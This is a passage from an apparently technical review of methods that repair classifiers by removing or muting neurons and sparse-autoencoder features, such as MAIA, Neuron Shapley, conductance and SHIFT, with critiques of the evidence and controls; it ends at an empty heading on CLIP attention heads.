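Ordinary accuracy fell by only 0.6 points for the robust network and at most 0.1 for the others. Neuhaus and colleagues regard part of the 0.6-point drop as a good sign. Cropping had removed the object from some test images of hockey pucks and balance beams, so the original network could have been right only by using the surroundings.

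### Letting an agent test the neurons

MILAN and the workers in Singla and Feizi's study both interpret a neuron using the images that activate it most. This is risky when an object and a cue nearly always appear together. If those images all show a corgi on a beach, it's impossible to tell from them whether the neuron responds to the corgi or the beach. Finding out takes an experiment, such as testing the neuron on an image of a corgi in the snow.

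*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces MAIA, an agent that runs such experiments. It uses GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, to write short programs that can find the images that activate a neuron most strongly, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure how the neuron responds. The agent then revises its hypothesis and tests again.

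Researchers applied MAIA to a ResNet-18 trained on Spawrious, a set of generated pictures of four dog breeds. Each breed mostly appears with one background in the training images, but the test images change the pairings. The researchers first selected 50 of the 512 last-layer neurons, using a regression that sets most weights to zero. MAIA tested each of the 50 and kept only those that responded to a single breed across different backgrounds, which left 22. The researchers then fitted a new final layer to these neurons, using images with the original, misleading pairings.

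| Last-layer neurons used | Number | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All (original classifier) | 512 | 73.1% |
| Preselected by regression | 50 | 77.9% |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | 70.5% |
| Strongest by regression | 22 | 75.7% |
| Chosen from GPT-4V descriptions | 23 | 69.0% |
| Chosen from MILAN descriptions | 23 | 78.6% |
| Chosen by MAIA | 22 | 83.7% |
| Chosen by regression on balanced images | 22 | 86.5% |

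MAIA's selection improved accuracy by 10.6 points over the original classifier, but 4.8 of those points came from the preselection. The best evidence that the agent's choices mattered is the comparison with the random control. Accuracy with MAIA's neurons was 13.2 points higher than with the same number of random neurons, which averaged 70.5% over 100 draws with a spread of about 5 points.

The two rows based on descriptions suggest that experiments help. GPT-4V did worse than random selection when it only described the images that most strongly activated each neuron, but it made the best selection from these 50 neurons when it could run experiments. MILAN's descriptions did better than GPT-4V's, but with only one selection each, it is hard to tell how much of the difference was luck.

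This repair is easier than MILAN's for two reasons. It selects neurons to keep rather than neurons to delete, so the new classifier ignores 490 of the 512. The experimenters also refitted the final layer afterwards, so its weights could adjust to the missing neurons. They didn't have to choose replacement values for those neurons, because the refitted layer doesn't use their outputs. The table therefore shows the combined effect of selection and refitting.

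MAIA didn't need balanced images, in which each breed appears equally often with every background. But Shaham and colleagues gave it a strong hint about the kind of cue to look for. They named the five backgrounds in its instructions and told it to reject neurons that depended on anything other than the dog, though they never specified which breed went with which background. With 320 balanced images, ordinary regression chose 22 neurons that did even better, at 86.5% accuracy. MAIA is therefore most useful when someone suspects a cue but can't collect balanced images.

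The image editor sometimes removed the wrong object or changed too much of the picture, and MAIA sometimes stopped testing too early. In one case, it described a neuron based on a single generated underwater picture that activated the neuron strongly, without trying others. Shaham and colleagues conclude that people still need to supervise MAIA. The paper doesn't report accuracy on the original pairings after the repair, so any loss of accuracy on familiar images is unknown.

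### Newer methods

Recent work has improved methods for diagnosing neurons more than methods for removing them. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly uses a language model to propose a description and an image generator to make five pictures of it, then measures the neuron's response. For one neuron, the initial label was "pool table", but the loop found that the neuron responded more strongly to weightlifting. LINE averaged 0.95 on Kopf and colleagues' test. That score is probably somewhat inflated, because LINE searches for descriptions whose generated pictures activate the neuron, which is close to what the test measures.

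Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025) apply an agent to a whole model instead of single neurons. In *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, the agent detects which visual attributes the model relies on but doesn't remove that reliance. Cost is still an obstacle to testing every neuron. *AnyBottle* (2026) describes MAIA as impractical for thousands of features but affordable once another method has reduced them to a handful, as the regression did in the Spawrious experiment.

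A different approach does without descriptions. Zheng, Ye and Zhang (2025), in *NeuronTune*, look for neurons that are more active when the classifier is wrong. For each class, they calculate

$$\delta_i=\mathrm{Med}(\text{activity of neuron } i \text{ on misclassified images})-\mathrm{Med}(\text{its activity on correctly classified images})$$

where Med is the median. If $\delta_i$ is positive, they set the neuron to zero and retrain the final layer. Consider a classifier that takes waterbirds on land for landbirds. Most of the waterbirds it gets wrong are on land, so a neuron for land backgrounds will be more active on those images than on the waterbirds it gets right. The method selects this neuron without anyone having to know that backgrounds are the problem.

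Zheng and colleagues prove that the procedure brings a simplified linear classifier closer to an unbiased one if its neurons respond about equally to the cue and to the object. They expect worst-group accuracy to improve and average accuracy to fall slightly. In their experiments on images and text, the procedure also reduced reliance on spurious cues.

NeuronTune needs some images in which the cue misleads the classifier. In Hernandez and colleagues' training data, every caption was correct, so the classifier would probably have made most of its mistakes on images without captions, where text neurons have low activations. The text neurons' $\delta_i$ would then be negative, and NeuronTune would keep them. Similarly, Singla and Feizi had avoided selecting neurons by their association with errors because a classifier can get every image right by using a spurious cue.

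Accurately describing what a neuron detects doesn't guarantee that changing it will help. *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions* (2026) examined a network that reconstructs radar images, which often contain grainy noise called speckle. Some neurons responded selectively to speckle, but restoring their responses didn't improve the reconstruction. This is only indirect evidence about repairing classifiers, because the network isn't a classifier and the intervention didn't delete neurons.

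## Can units be chosen by measuring their effect on the failure?

Experimenters could also skip the descriptions, switch off each unit in turn and remove those whose absence makes the failure rarer. This works if a single unit causes the failure, but it can miss the cause completely if two units do the same job.

### When each unit covers for the other

Suppose units A and B can each produce a failure that lowers a classifier's accuracy by 10 points. Removing only one of them changes nothing because the other still produces the failure. Testing the units one at a time would therefore show no effect for either, although removing both would recover all 10 points.

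The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in the 1950s to divide a group's winnings fairly among its members, avoids this mistake by averaging a unit's effect over all combinations of the other units. Start with both units off and switch them on one after the other. If A comes first, it adds 10 points of failure and B adds nothing. If B comes first, B adds 10 and A adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each unit gets 5. For $n$ units, the formula is

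$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{V(S\cup\{i\})-V(S)}{\binom{n-1}{|S|}}$$

Here $N$ is the set of all units, $V(S)$ is the size of the failure when only the units in $S$ are on, and $|S|$ is the number of units in $S$. For unit A, $S$ is either empty or contains only B, so the value is ½ × [(10 − 0) + (10 − 10)] = 5.

A high Shapley value still doesn't tell experimenters how many units to remove. Compare this failure with one that occurs only when both units are on:

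| Units left on | Failure if either unit is enough | Failure if both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 10 | 0 |
| B only | 10 | 0 |
| A and B | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley value of each unit | 5 | 5 |

Although the values are identical, both units have to be removed in the middle column, while removing either one is enough in the last. Removing the other as well would risk extra damage without further benefit. As Dixit and colleagues note, individual values don't reveal such dependencies, so one has to analyse pairs of units or test the removal.

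*Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (Fakhar and Hilgetag, 2022) examines a small network that plays the arcade game Space Invaders. Removing neuron 0 alone barely changed the score, but this neuron had the highest Shapley value, as estimated from 1,000 random orderings of the neurons. Its importance came mainly from a connection back to itself. Cutting only that connection did more damage than cutting any other connection or removing the whole neuron.

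The two methods also disagreed about which neurons were harmful. The score improved when Fakhar and Hilgetag removed either of two neurons, but the Shapley analysis gave a negative value to a different neuron. For removing just one neuron, testing neurons one at a time is the better guide because it measures the effect of exactly that edit, while the Shapley value averages over many heavily damaged networks.

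Biologists had met the same problem in living systems, where deleting a single gene often has little visible effect because duplicates or alternative pathways take over. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) describe this in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*, and calculate Shapley values for yeast genes and for pairs of neurons in a worm. One pair had a negative value for finding attractive chemicals, so on average the worm would find them better without it. But that pair also helps the worm avoid toxic chemicals. A negative value therefore shows only that a unit is harmful for the task measured.

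### Estimating the value in a large network

*Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) calculated Shapley values for the filters of image classifiers, using mean ablation with averages from a set of validation images. One of the networks, Inception-v3, has 17,216 filters, and the number of possible combinations of filters has more than 5,000 digits. Three shortcuts make an estimate feasible.

The method samples random removal orders instead of testing every combination of filters. For each order, it starts with the intact network, removes the filters one at a time and records how much the performance changes at each step. The average change from removing a filter, taken over many orders, is an unbiased estimate of its Shapley value.

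Early truncation ends each run once the network has effectively stopped working. Randomly removing about 10% of Inception-v3's filters ruins it, and further removals then make almost no difference. The method counts the effects of those further removals as zero, which saves more than 90% of the computation in each run. A filter's value therefore depends almost entirely on what it does while at least nine-tenths of the filters are still in place. This suits repair, which also removes only a few units.

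The last shortcut is a bandit method, named after the problem of a gambler deciding which slot machines to keep trying. Ghorbani and Zou wanted to find the 100 filters with the largest values and didn't need precise values for the others. The method keeps a confidence interval for every filter and continues to sample only those whose interval contains the current 100th-largest value. If that value is 0.004, the method keeps sampling a filter whose interval runs from 0.002 to 0.006, but stops sampling one whose interval runs from 0.010 to 0.020 because that filter is safely in the top 100.

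On a smaller network, the bandit method needed 8.7% of the samples that plain sampling required, and it ranked the filters almost identically. The calculation still takes a lot of computing time. For Inception-v3 it took 21 hours on 100 machines, and Dixit and colleagues needed almost nine days on one graphics processor for a language model with only 256 units.

The filters with the highest Shapley values do matter. Removing the top 10 lowered Inception-v3's accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8%, whereas removing 20 random filters did not change it. Ghorbani and Zou also looked for the filters that matter most for recognizing each of four classes, such as zebras and dumbbells. Removing the filters with the highest Shapley values hurt recognition of the class more than removing filters chosen by testing them one at a time.

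One of the most valuable filters for recognizing dumbbells responded to people with visible arms, a spurious cue. Like the text neurons in Hernandez and colleagues' classifier, this filter looks useful on ordinary images. Finding the filters responsible for a failure therefore requires measuring their effect on images where the failure occurs.

### Repairing a gender classifier

Ghorbani and Zou did this with SqueezeNet, a small network they had trained to classify celebrity faces as male or female. It was 98.0% accurate on other celebrity photographs. On PPB, a set of faces that represents Black and white women and men equally, its average accuracy was 84.9%. For Black women it was 54.7%, barely better than guessing.

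They measured performance by accuracy on PPB and removed the filters with the most negative Shapley values, which were the ones that lowered this accuracy. Accuracy on Black women's faces rose to 81.9% and average accuracy to 91.7%. According to the paper, accuracy on the celebrity photographs dropped only a little.

The averages suggest that accuracy on men's faces fell, though these figures don't show it directly. If the four groups count equally, the gain of 27.2 points for Black women raises the average by 27.2/4, or 6.8 points, which is the entire increase from 84.9% to 91.7%. White women's accuracy also improved substantially, so a drop for men probably offset that gain.

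Removing filters may have partly worked by making the classifier answer "female" more often, which can make it more accurate on women but less accurate on men. Ghorbani and Zou could have tested this by keeping all the filters and shifting only the classifier's decision threshold, but they report no such comparison. If a new threshold did just as well, the removed filters would not be a special source of the bias.

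### Were the same faces used to choose the filters and score the repair?

Ghorbani and Zou calculated the Shapley values on half of the PPB faces and reported accuracy on the other half. This split matters because choosing units and testing the repair on the same data makes the repair look better than it is. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* calls this error circular analysis, or "double dipping".

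The error is especially serious when there are thousands of units to choose from. SqueezeNet has 2,976 filters. Suppose none of them is harmful, but removing a filter changes accuracy on one particular set of faces by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the 2,976 removals would then appear to improve accuracy by about 1.7 points, but its expected improvement on new faces would be zero.

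The split rules out this explanation for the 27-point gain, but Ghorbani and Zou don't say how they decided how many filters to remove. If they picked the number that gave the best accuracy on the second half, the gain is still slightly overstated, as was Hernandez and colleagues' result when they stopped at 13 text neurons. Both halves also come from the same collection, so the test doesn't show whether the repair would work on other kinds of photographs.

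More importantly, the paper reports no random-unit control for this repair. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, show why one is needed. Their method, SHARPEN, uses approximate Shapley values to choose neurons but adjusts their weights instead of switching them off. They repeated the adjustment on an equal number of random neurons, and on the neurons ranked least suspicious.

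| Reduction in the failure | Random neurons | Least suspicious neurons | Most suspicious neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden trigger that forces a chosen answer | 0.5% | 0.05% | 99.1% |
| Deliberately misleading images | 0.5% | 0.7% | 95.0% |
| Unequal income predictions by race | 36.4% | 16.7% | 90.8% |

For the first two failures, Sun and colleagues saw almost no effect unless they adjusted the right neurons. But adjusting random neurons reduced unfairness by more than a third as much as adjusting the right ones. Switching off random filters would probably help less, because SHARPEN searches for the weights that best reduce the failure. Even so, an improvement in fairness is weaker evidence of having found the responsible units than an improvement in either of the other failures.

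To locate a hidden trigger, SHARPEN's own selection method compares the faulty network with a clean version from before the attack. This is a practical drawback, because someone who has the clean version could use it instead of repairing the faulty one.

### Neuron conductance, a cheaper alternative

Calculating how a network's output depends on a unit doesn't require switching the unit off. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, start with a black image and gradually blend in the real one. At each step, they multiply the change in the unit's output by the sensitivity of the prediction to that output. The total is the unit's conductance:

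$$\mathrm{Cond}_y=\int_0^1\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the network's score for a class, $y$ is the unit's output, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 for the black image to 1 for the real one.

Adding up the steps matters because a unit's effect can level off. Suppose a unit's output rises from 0 to 2 as the image appears, and the score rises with it but stops at 1. For the finished image, a small change in the unit doesn't affect the score, so measuring only there would make the unit seem irrelevant. Conductance includes the earlier steps and attributes the full one-point rise in the score to the unit.

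Conductance can also handle two redundant units, where either alone can produce the full failure. Suppose units A and B both rise steadily from 0 to 1, and the failure is 10 times their sum, up to a maximum of 10. The failure reaches its maximum halfway through, when both units are at 0.5. Each has then contributed 5 points, the same as its Shapley value. But conductance divides the full effect among the units of each layer separately, so it can't divide responsibility between units in different layers.

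Dhamdhere and colleagues tested whether conductance predicts the effect of ablation by zeroing, one at a time, the ten filters with the highest conductance for each of 100 images. The correlation between conductance and the drop in the class score was 0.79, compared with 0.07 when they ranked filters by activity instead. Methods that choose units mainly because they are highly active when a failure occurs may therefore select units whose removal has little effect.

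In Ghorbani and Zou's comparison, conductance was less effective than Neuron Shapley for choosing which filters to remove. Removing 105 filters chosen by conductance raised accuracy on PPB from 84.9% to 88.7%, whereas removing far fewer chosen by Neuron Shapley raised it to 91.7%. An obvious explanation is that Neuron Shapley measures how removing filters affects the accuracy that the repair is meant to improve. Conductance is calculated without removing any filters and measures how the intact network arrives at its scores for individual images.

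Ghorbani and Zou describe the two methods as taking about the same time, with 19 hours for conductance on Inception-v3 and 21 for Neuron Shapley. However, they computed conductance separately for each filter. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, had already shown that ordinary gradients at the hidden layer can be used to get the same result. A single backward pass gives these gradients for all filters at once. With the 100 images and 50 steps that Ghorbani and Zou used, this would take roughly 5,000 passes instead of their 46 million. Conductance could therefore be a fast way to list candidates, which experimenters could then test by ablation.

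### Removing filters that an attack exploits

An adversarial attack changes an image too slightly for a person to notice but makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Ghorbani and Zou looked for the filters in Inception-v3 that such an attack depends on. They measured the attack's success rate minus the classifier's accuracy on unaltered images. Shapley values are additive, so a filter's score is its contribution to the attack's success minus its contribution to that accuracy. A filter that the attack exploits therefore ranks lower if the classifier also needs it for unaltered images.

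Removing the 16 highest-scoring filters cut the attack's success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1% and lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 74% to 67%. Choosing filters by conductance instead meant removing 20 for the same protection, and accuracy fell to 53.2%. The choice of filters therefore made a large difference to how much accuracy was lost.

The 0.1% greatly overstates the protection, because the attack targeted the original network. Ghorbani and Zou acknowledge that a new attack designed against the repaired network still works. They also tried altered images made to fool other networks. The success of these attacks fell by 37% on average, which is useful but far less than the near-total protection against the original attack.

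As in Kowalczuk and colleagues' pruned diffusion models, the units were important for one way of producing the failure, but the network had others. A repair that has to withstand an opponent needs to be tested against an opponent who can respond to it.

### Neurons that memorise the exceptions

A network can also classify atypical training images correctly by memorising them. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, You, Dai and colleagues (2025) suspected that this explains why classifiers are less accurate on new images of minority groups, such as waterbirds on land, than on training images of the same groups. They looked for the neurons responsible in a ResNet-50 trained on Waterbirds.

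They selected the neurons with either the largest gradients, which measure how strongly a group's error depends on each neuron's weights, or the largest weights, regardless of the group. They then zeroed the top one, two or three. The table shows how much accuracy changed after zeroing the three neurons with the largest weights.

| Group | Training accuracy before | Change in training accuracy | Change in test accuracy |
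|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 97.3% | 0.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Landbirds on water | 47.8% | 1.6 points | 2.2 points |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% | 10.7 points | 0.3 points |
| Waterbirds on water | 97.6% | 0.3 points | 0.2 points |

You et al. conclude that a few neurons memorise the minority images. The figures for waterbirds on land fit this, since training accuracy changed much more than test accuracy, but there are only 56 such training images, so a change of 10.7 points is six photographs. For landbirds on water, removing the same three neurons changed training accuracy slightly less than test accuracy, although removing only the top neuron gave the expected pattern.

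A comparison with randomly chosen neurons would be especially useful here. The network already misclassifies many minority images and probably classifies many others correctly by only a narrow margin, so almost any disturbance could change its predictions on them. You et al. also added noise to the selected neurons and replaced their weights with random ones, but they describe no test that did the same to randomly chosen neurons. Without that test, the experiment shows that minority groups are more sensitive to these changes, but not that the selected neurons affect those groups more than other neurons would.

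Memorisation can't fully explain the poor accuracy, either. The network got more than half of the landbirds on water wrong even in training, so it had not memorised most of them. Its test accuracy on this group was 35.7%, 12 points below its training accuracy. Memorisation might account for those 12 points, but the other errors need another explanation, such as reliance on the background.

The most important result for repair is that test accuracy changed little. Removing a neuron that memorises exceptions makes the network misclassify a few training images, but doesn't teach it to recognise a waterbird without water. Removing memorisation helps a diffusion model because reproducing the memorised picture is itself the failure, whereas in a classifier memorisation only hides the failure on the training data. Measuring a unit's effect on training accuracy would therefore be misleading, because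 the memorising neurons would look useful.

You et al. improved the classifier by training it further. At the start of each pass through the data, they made a copy of the network without the selected neurons, then trained the full network to produce internal features similar to the copy's. The final network kept all its neurons. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 64.0% to 80.9% when they selected neurons by weight size, and to 77.3% when they used gradients.

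This gain is not strong evidence that they found the right neurons, since they don't report a test in which the copy lacks random neurons instead. The gain also depended heavily on the settings. Starting the extra training after 30 passes instead of 40 reduced worst-group accuracy from 80.9% to 65.9%, and giving the ordinary classification loss too much weight reduced it to 60.0%, below the starting point. You and colleagues state that all their accuracy figures come from the test set. If they used these figures to pick the settings, the 80.9% is too high, just as a repair's score is too high when it is measured on the images used to choose its units.

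## What if the same neuron also carries useful information?

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. If a neuron responds to both a spurious cue and part of the object, ablating it removes both signals.

A layer might have two neurons that both respond to the shape of a cow and to grass. Neuron A outputs shape + grass, and neuron B outputs shape + 2 × grass, where each feature is 1 when present and 0 when absent.

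| Image | Neuron A | Neuron B | A and B with grass subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 2 | 3 | 1, 1 |
| Cow on a beach | 1 | 1 | 1, 1 |
| Empty meadow | 1 | 2 | 0, 0 |
| Empty beach | 0 | 0 | 0, 0 |

Ablating B leaves only A, which outputs 1 for both the cow on a beach and the empty meadow, so the classifier can't tell them apart. Ablating A is worse, because B is more active for the empty meadow than for the cow on a beach.

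The layer contains enough information to recognise cows. Grass always adds 1 to A and 2 to B, so subtracting this pattern leaves two neurons that respond only to cows. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to find such patterns. The classifier could also cancel the grass without removing anything by computing 2 × A − B, which always equals the shape.

### How mixed are the neurons in a real classifier?

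Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, measured how well image classifiers separate spurious cues from useful features. One of their datasets, from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), contains photographs of benign and malignant skin tumours. A coloured patch is visible in 47% of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones, so a classifier can learn that a patch means "benign" and could then miss a cancer in a patient who has a patch. To test for this error, Le and colleagues inserted patches into photographs of malignant tumours.

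They gave each neuron in the last layer before the classification a spurious score. Grad-CAM, the method that Tousi and colleagues used to locate defects, highlights the part of the image that most affects the neuron. The score is the share of this region that lies on the patch, averaged over $N$ images:

$$s_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\sum b_{ij}\odot m_j}{\sum b_{ij}}$$

Here $b_{ij}$ marks the highlighted pixels for neuron $i$ in image $j$, $m_j$ marks the pixels of the patch, and $\odot$ keeps the pixels in both. If 40 of 50 highlighted pixels lie on the patch, the score for that image is 0.8.

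In a ResNet18, the scores ranged from 0 to 0.8. Neurons above 0.7 consistently focused on the patch, and those below 0.2 on the tumour. Those in between focused on either one, depending on the image. Grad-CAM's regions are coarse, so some of these neurons may be less mixed than they look.

Le and colleagues then tried two kinds of removal. In the first, they disconnected the neurons with scores above 0.7. In the second, they set aside the benign training images with a patch, searched the whole network for connections it didn't need for classifying the remaining training images, and removed those connections. The table shows the accuracy for each group.

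| Group | Original | Patch neurons removed | Patch connections removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 92% | 90% | 93% |
| Benign, patch | 99% | 100% | 93% |
| Malignant, no patch | 57% | 59% | 49% |
| Malignant, patch | 37% | 40% | 45% |

Removing the clearest patch neurons did little harm, but it raised accuracy on the worst group by only three points. Part of this gain may come from the model answering "malignant" slightly more often, since accuracy on benign tumours without a patch fell. Le and colleagues report no comparison with random neurons. They conclude that they could find some of the critical neurons but not all of them.

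The second removal almost eliminated the patch's influence. Accuracy within each class was then nearly the same with and without it. But the network also became worse at recognising malignant tumours in images without a patch. No malignant training image had contained a patch, so the removed connections evidently did something else as well. Removing the same number of randomly chosen connections would show how much of this loss comes from pruning in general.

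Le and colleagues found no clear group of patch neurons in vision transformers, which split the picture into small squares and exchange information between them through attention heads. The average spurious score on the skin images was 0.23, compared with 0.40 in the ResNet18. In one layer, four of the twelve attention heads linked the tumour to the coloured patch, so information about the two was already mixed before the last layer.

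Even a badly biased network usually contains some useful information worth preserving. Le and colleagues trained a ResNet18 on Waterbirds images that included no landbirds on water and no waterbirds on land. It still recognised 34% of landbirds on water and 22% of waterbirds on land, whereas a network that used only the background would have got almost none right.

### Muting features instead of neurons

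A sparse autoencoder describes the activity of a whole layer as a sum of patterns, called features:

$$x\approx b+\sum_i h_i v_i$$

Here $x$ lists the outputs of all neurons in the layer, $b$ is a constant, $v_i$ is the pattern that feature $i$ adds to the neurons, and $h_i$ is how active that feature is. In the toy layer, grass has the pattern (1, 2) and shape has the pattern (1, 1). A real autoencoder usually has many more features than the layer has neurons. It learns them by minimising

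$$L=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\lVert x_j-\hat{x}_j\rVert^2+\lambda\,\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\sum_{i}|h_{ij}|$$

over $M$ images. The first term penalises differences between the real activity $x_j$ and the reconstruction $\hat{x}_j$. The second penalises feature activity, so that only a few features are active for any one image. This makes it more likely, though not certain, that each feature represents one thing.

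Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, used these features to repair classifiers. They trained an autoencoder on the last layer before classification, then recorded each feature's activity on a small set of images labelled for the cue. They set to zero the 1% of features whose activity had the highest correlation with the cue's presence. The autoencoder then reconstructed the layer from the remaining features and passed the result to the unchanged classifier.

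The labelled images included equal numbers from each combination of class and cue, so knowing the class didn't help to predict the cue. In the ordinary training data, a feature for benign tumours would also correlate with the patch, and the method might mute it by mistake.

They tested the method on ISIC, where they describe the coloured patches as bandages, and on Waterbirds. In the Waterbirds training images, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. The test set has 100 images of each of the four combinations of bird and background. The table compares worst-group accuracy after muting with worst-group accuracy after last-layer retraining, which refits the classifier's final weights on balanced data.

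| Network and images | Original | Muting, 25 labels per group | Retraining, 25 labels per group | Muting, 200 labels per group | Retraining, 200 labels per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, skin | 33.5% | 74.9% | 20.6% | 74.8% | 73.0% |
| AlexNet, skin | 38.6% | 52.8% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |
| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 83.3% | 78.4% | 83.6% | 83.4% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 41.2% | 58.4% | 50.3% | 57.0% |

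With ResNet50, muting worked very well even with few labels. On the skin images, the average accuracy over the four groups rose from 71.6% to 83.0%. The worst group gained 41.4 points, which accounts for 10.4 points of the 11.4-point rise in the average, so the other groups didn't lose accuracy on average. With only 100 test images per group, the worst-group figures have a standard error of about four points, which is small compared with the gain.

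The labels could even come from a single class. ResNet50 still reached 74.3% with labels for 25 benign images with a bandage and 25 without. This is useful in medicine, where images of malignant tumours with the cue may be too rare to collect.

AlexNet, a much older network, benefited less from muting. On Waterbirds with 25 labels per group, muting reached only 41.2%, while retraining reached 58.4%. Using 200 labels per group raised muting only to 50.3%. More labels help to identify the right features, so the remaining problem may be that the autoencoder didn't separate the background from the bird in this network. Muting 1% may also have been too little.

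Ahsan and colleagues mute features rather than neurons because they expect that muting mixed neurons would be catastrophic for performance. They don't test this. Le and colleagues removed the most patch-focused neurons from a ResNet18 with almost no loss in performance, but they left the mixed neurons in place. A direct test would mute the neurons that correlate most with the cue and compare the result with muting features in the same network.

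### What does it mean if most features are expendable?

As Ahsan and colleagues muted more features in the Waterbirds ResNet50, accuracy rose sharply and then stayed level until they had muted over 70%. They interpret this as a stable separation between the cue and the useful features. The plateau also means nobody has to tune the percentage carefully.

The plateau is weaker evidence that the method removes only what it should. If muting 1% of the features works about as well as muting 60%, most of the additional features make little difference to the test, so a feature can be on the list without carrying the cue. The sharp initial rise is better evidence, because it shows that at least some of the highest-ranked features matter. Muting a random 1% would test this directly, but Ahsan and colleagues report no such control.

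The task's simplicity may also explain the plateau. Distinguishing two kinds of bird may require only a few features, so a classifier can lose many others without making more mistakes. If it had to name individual species, its accuracy might start to fall much earlier.

Even at the plateau, the network may still have some information about the background. The method starts with the features that have the highest positive correlation with the cue. If the cue is water, features that respond to land have a negative correlation and come last, so they may still be active when accuracy is at its best.

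### Removing one feature at a time

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, found that removing features had almost no effect, but the experiment was very different. Sharma trained a ConvNeXt classifier that distinguished 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy, and an autoencoder with 8,192 features. The experiment tested eight features that seemed to correspond to recognisable parts, such as landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings, using the 50 image regions that most activated each feature.

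The table compares blurring the region around the feature with removing the feature from the whole picture. The logit is the classifier's raw score for the correct class.

| Intervention | Drop in the correct class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the region around the feature | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Blur a random region | 1.074 | 4.5% |
| Remove the feature everywhere | 0.098 | 0% |
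| Remove a random feature everywhere | 0.000 | 0% |

The regions matter to the classifier, but removing one feature had only about 2% of the effect of blurring them. Blurring destroys everything visible in the region, including details that other features represent. Sharma suggests that the evidence for a class is spread over several features, so removing one understates the importance of the aircraft part it seems to represent.

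This doesn't contradict Ahsan and colleagues' results, because they muted a group of features together. One percent of Sharma's autoencoder would be about 82 features. The aircraft experiment also wasn't a repair, since most of the selected features were useful evidence for the class, but it shows that a feature may have little influence on the prediction even when the images that activate it most strongly look convincing.

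Individual features also mixed different parts of the aircraft. One responded mainly to rear landing gear but also to engines, and another responded to flap mechanisms and various parts of the fuselage. An autoencoder can therefore reduce the mixing without eliminating it. This autoencoder reproduced 99.8% of the variation in the layer's activity, so inaccurate reconstruction alone doesn't explain the poor separation.

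### Are features really better than neurons?

The most direct comparison comes from a text classifier. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) introduced SHIFT, a method in which a person decides which features to remove, in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They used short professional biographies to train a classifier, built on the small language model Pythia-70M, to distinguish professors from nurses. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

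SHIFT first finds the features that influence the classifier's answers. Removing thousands of features one by one would take too long, so it estimates the effect of each from the slope of the classifier's loss:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{IE}}=\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(0-a)$$

Here $m$ is the loss, which is higher when the classifier gives the correct label a lower probability, and $a$ is the feature's activity. If the activity is 3 and the slope is −0.2, removing the feature should raise the loss by about 0.6. Marks and colleagues used a more accurate version that averages the slope over several steps between the original activity and zero, much like conductance.

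This produced a list of 67 features. The researchers looked at the text that most activated each feature and the words that the feature made more likely. They judged 55 features irrelevant to the profession, for example because they promoted language associated with women, and set them to zero. They never used biographies of female professors or male nurses to make these choices.

The test data contained equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "agreement with gender" is how often the classifier gives the answer that the training pattern links to the person's gender, so 50% means gender doesn't help predict the answer.

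| Classifier | Correct profession | Agreement with gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with balanced labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features removed, chosen with balanced labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 features removed, chosen by people | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Same features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
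| Trained on balanced labels | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Marks and colleagues also wanted people to choose the neurons, but gave up because almost none were interpretable. Instead, they chose neurons by their effect on gender predictions in the balanced data. Even with this advantage, removing neurons worked much less well than removing features.

Part of the difference may come from removing equal numbers of features and neurons. In a separate test on grammar, fewer than 100 features explained most of the model's behaviour, while explaining half of it took about 1,500 neurons. If information about gender is similarly spread across neurons, 55 of them contain only a small share of it. Removing more neurons might erase more of this information, but it would also risk erasing more information about professions.

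It is harder to judge how much the people's choices contributed. Any two selections of 55 features from a list of 67 share at least 43, so the selection made with balanced labels was bound to resemble theirs. Removing a random 55 of the 67 would be a useful control. The 13-point advantage in the worst group does suggest that the choice of the last few features mattered. Selecting features by their effect on gender may have included some mixed features that also helped to recognise a profession.

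Retraining the classifier on the original biographies, in which gender still predicted the label perfectly, raised accuracy on the worst group from 76.0% to 89.0%. With most of the gender features gone, the classifier could apparently adjust to the remaining features without learning to rely on gender again.

### Removing attention heads from CLIP

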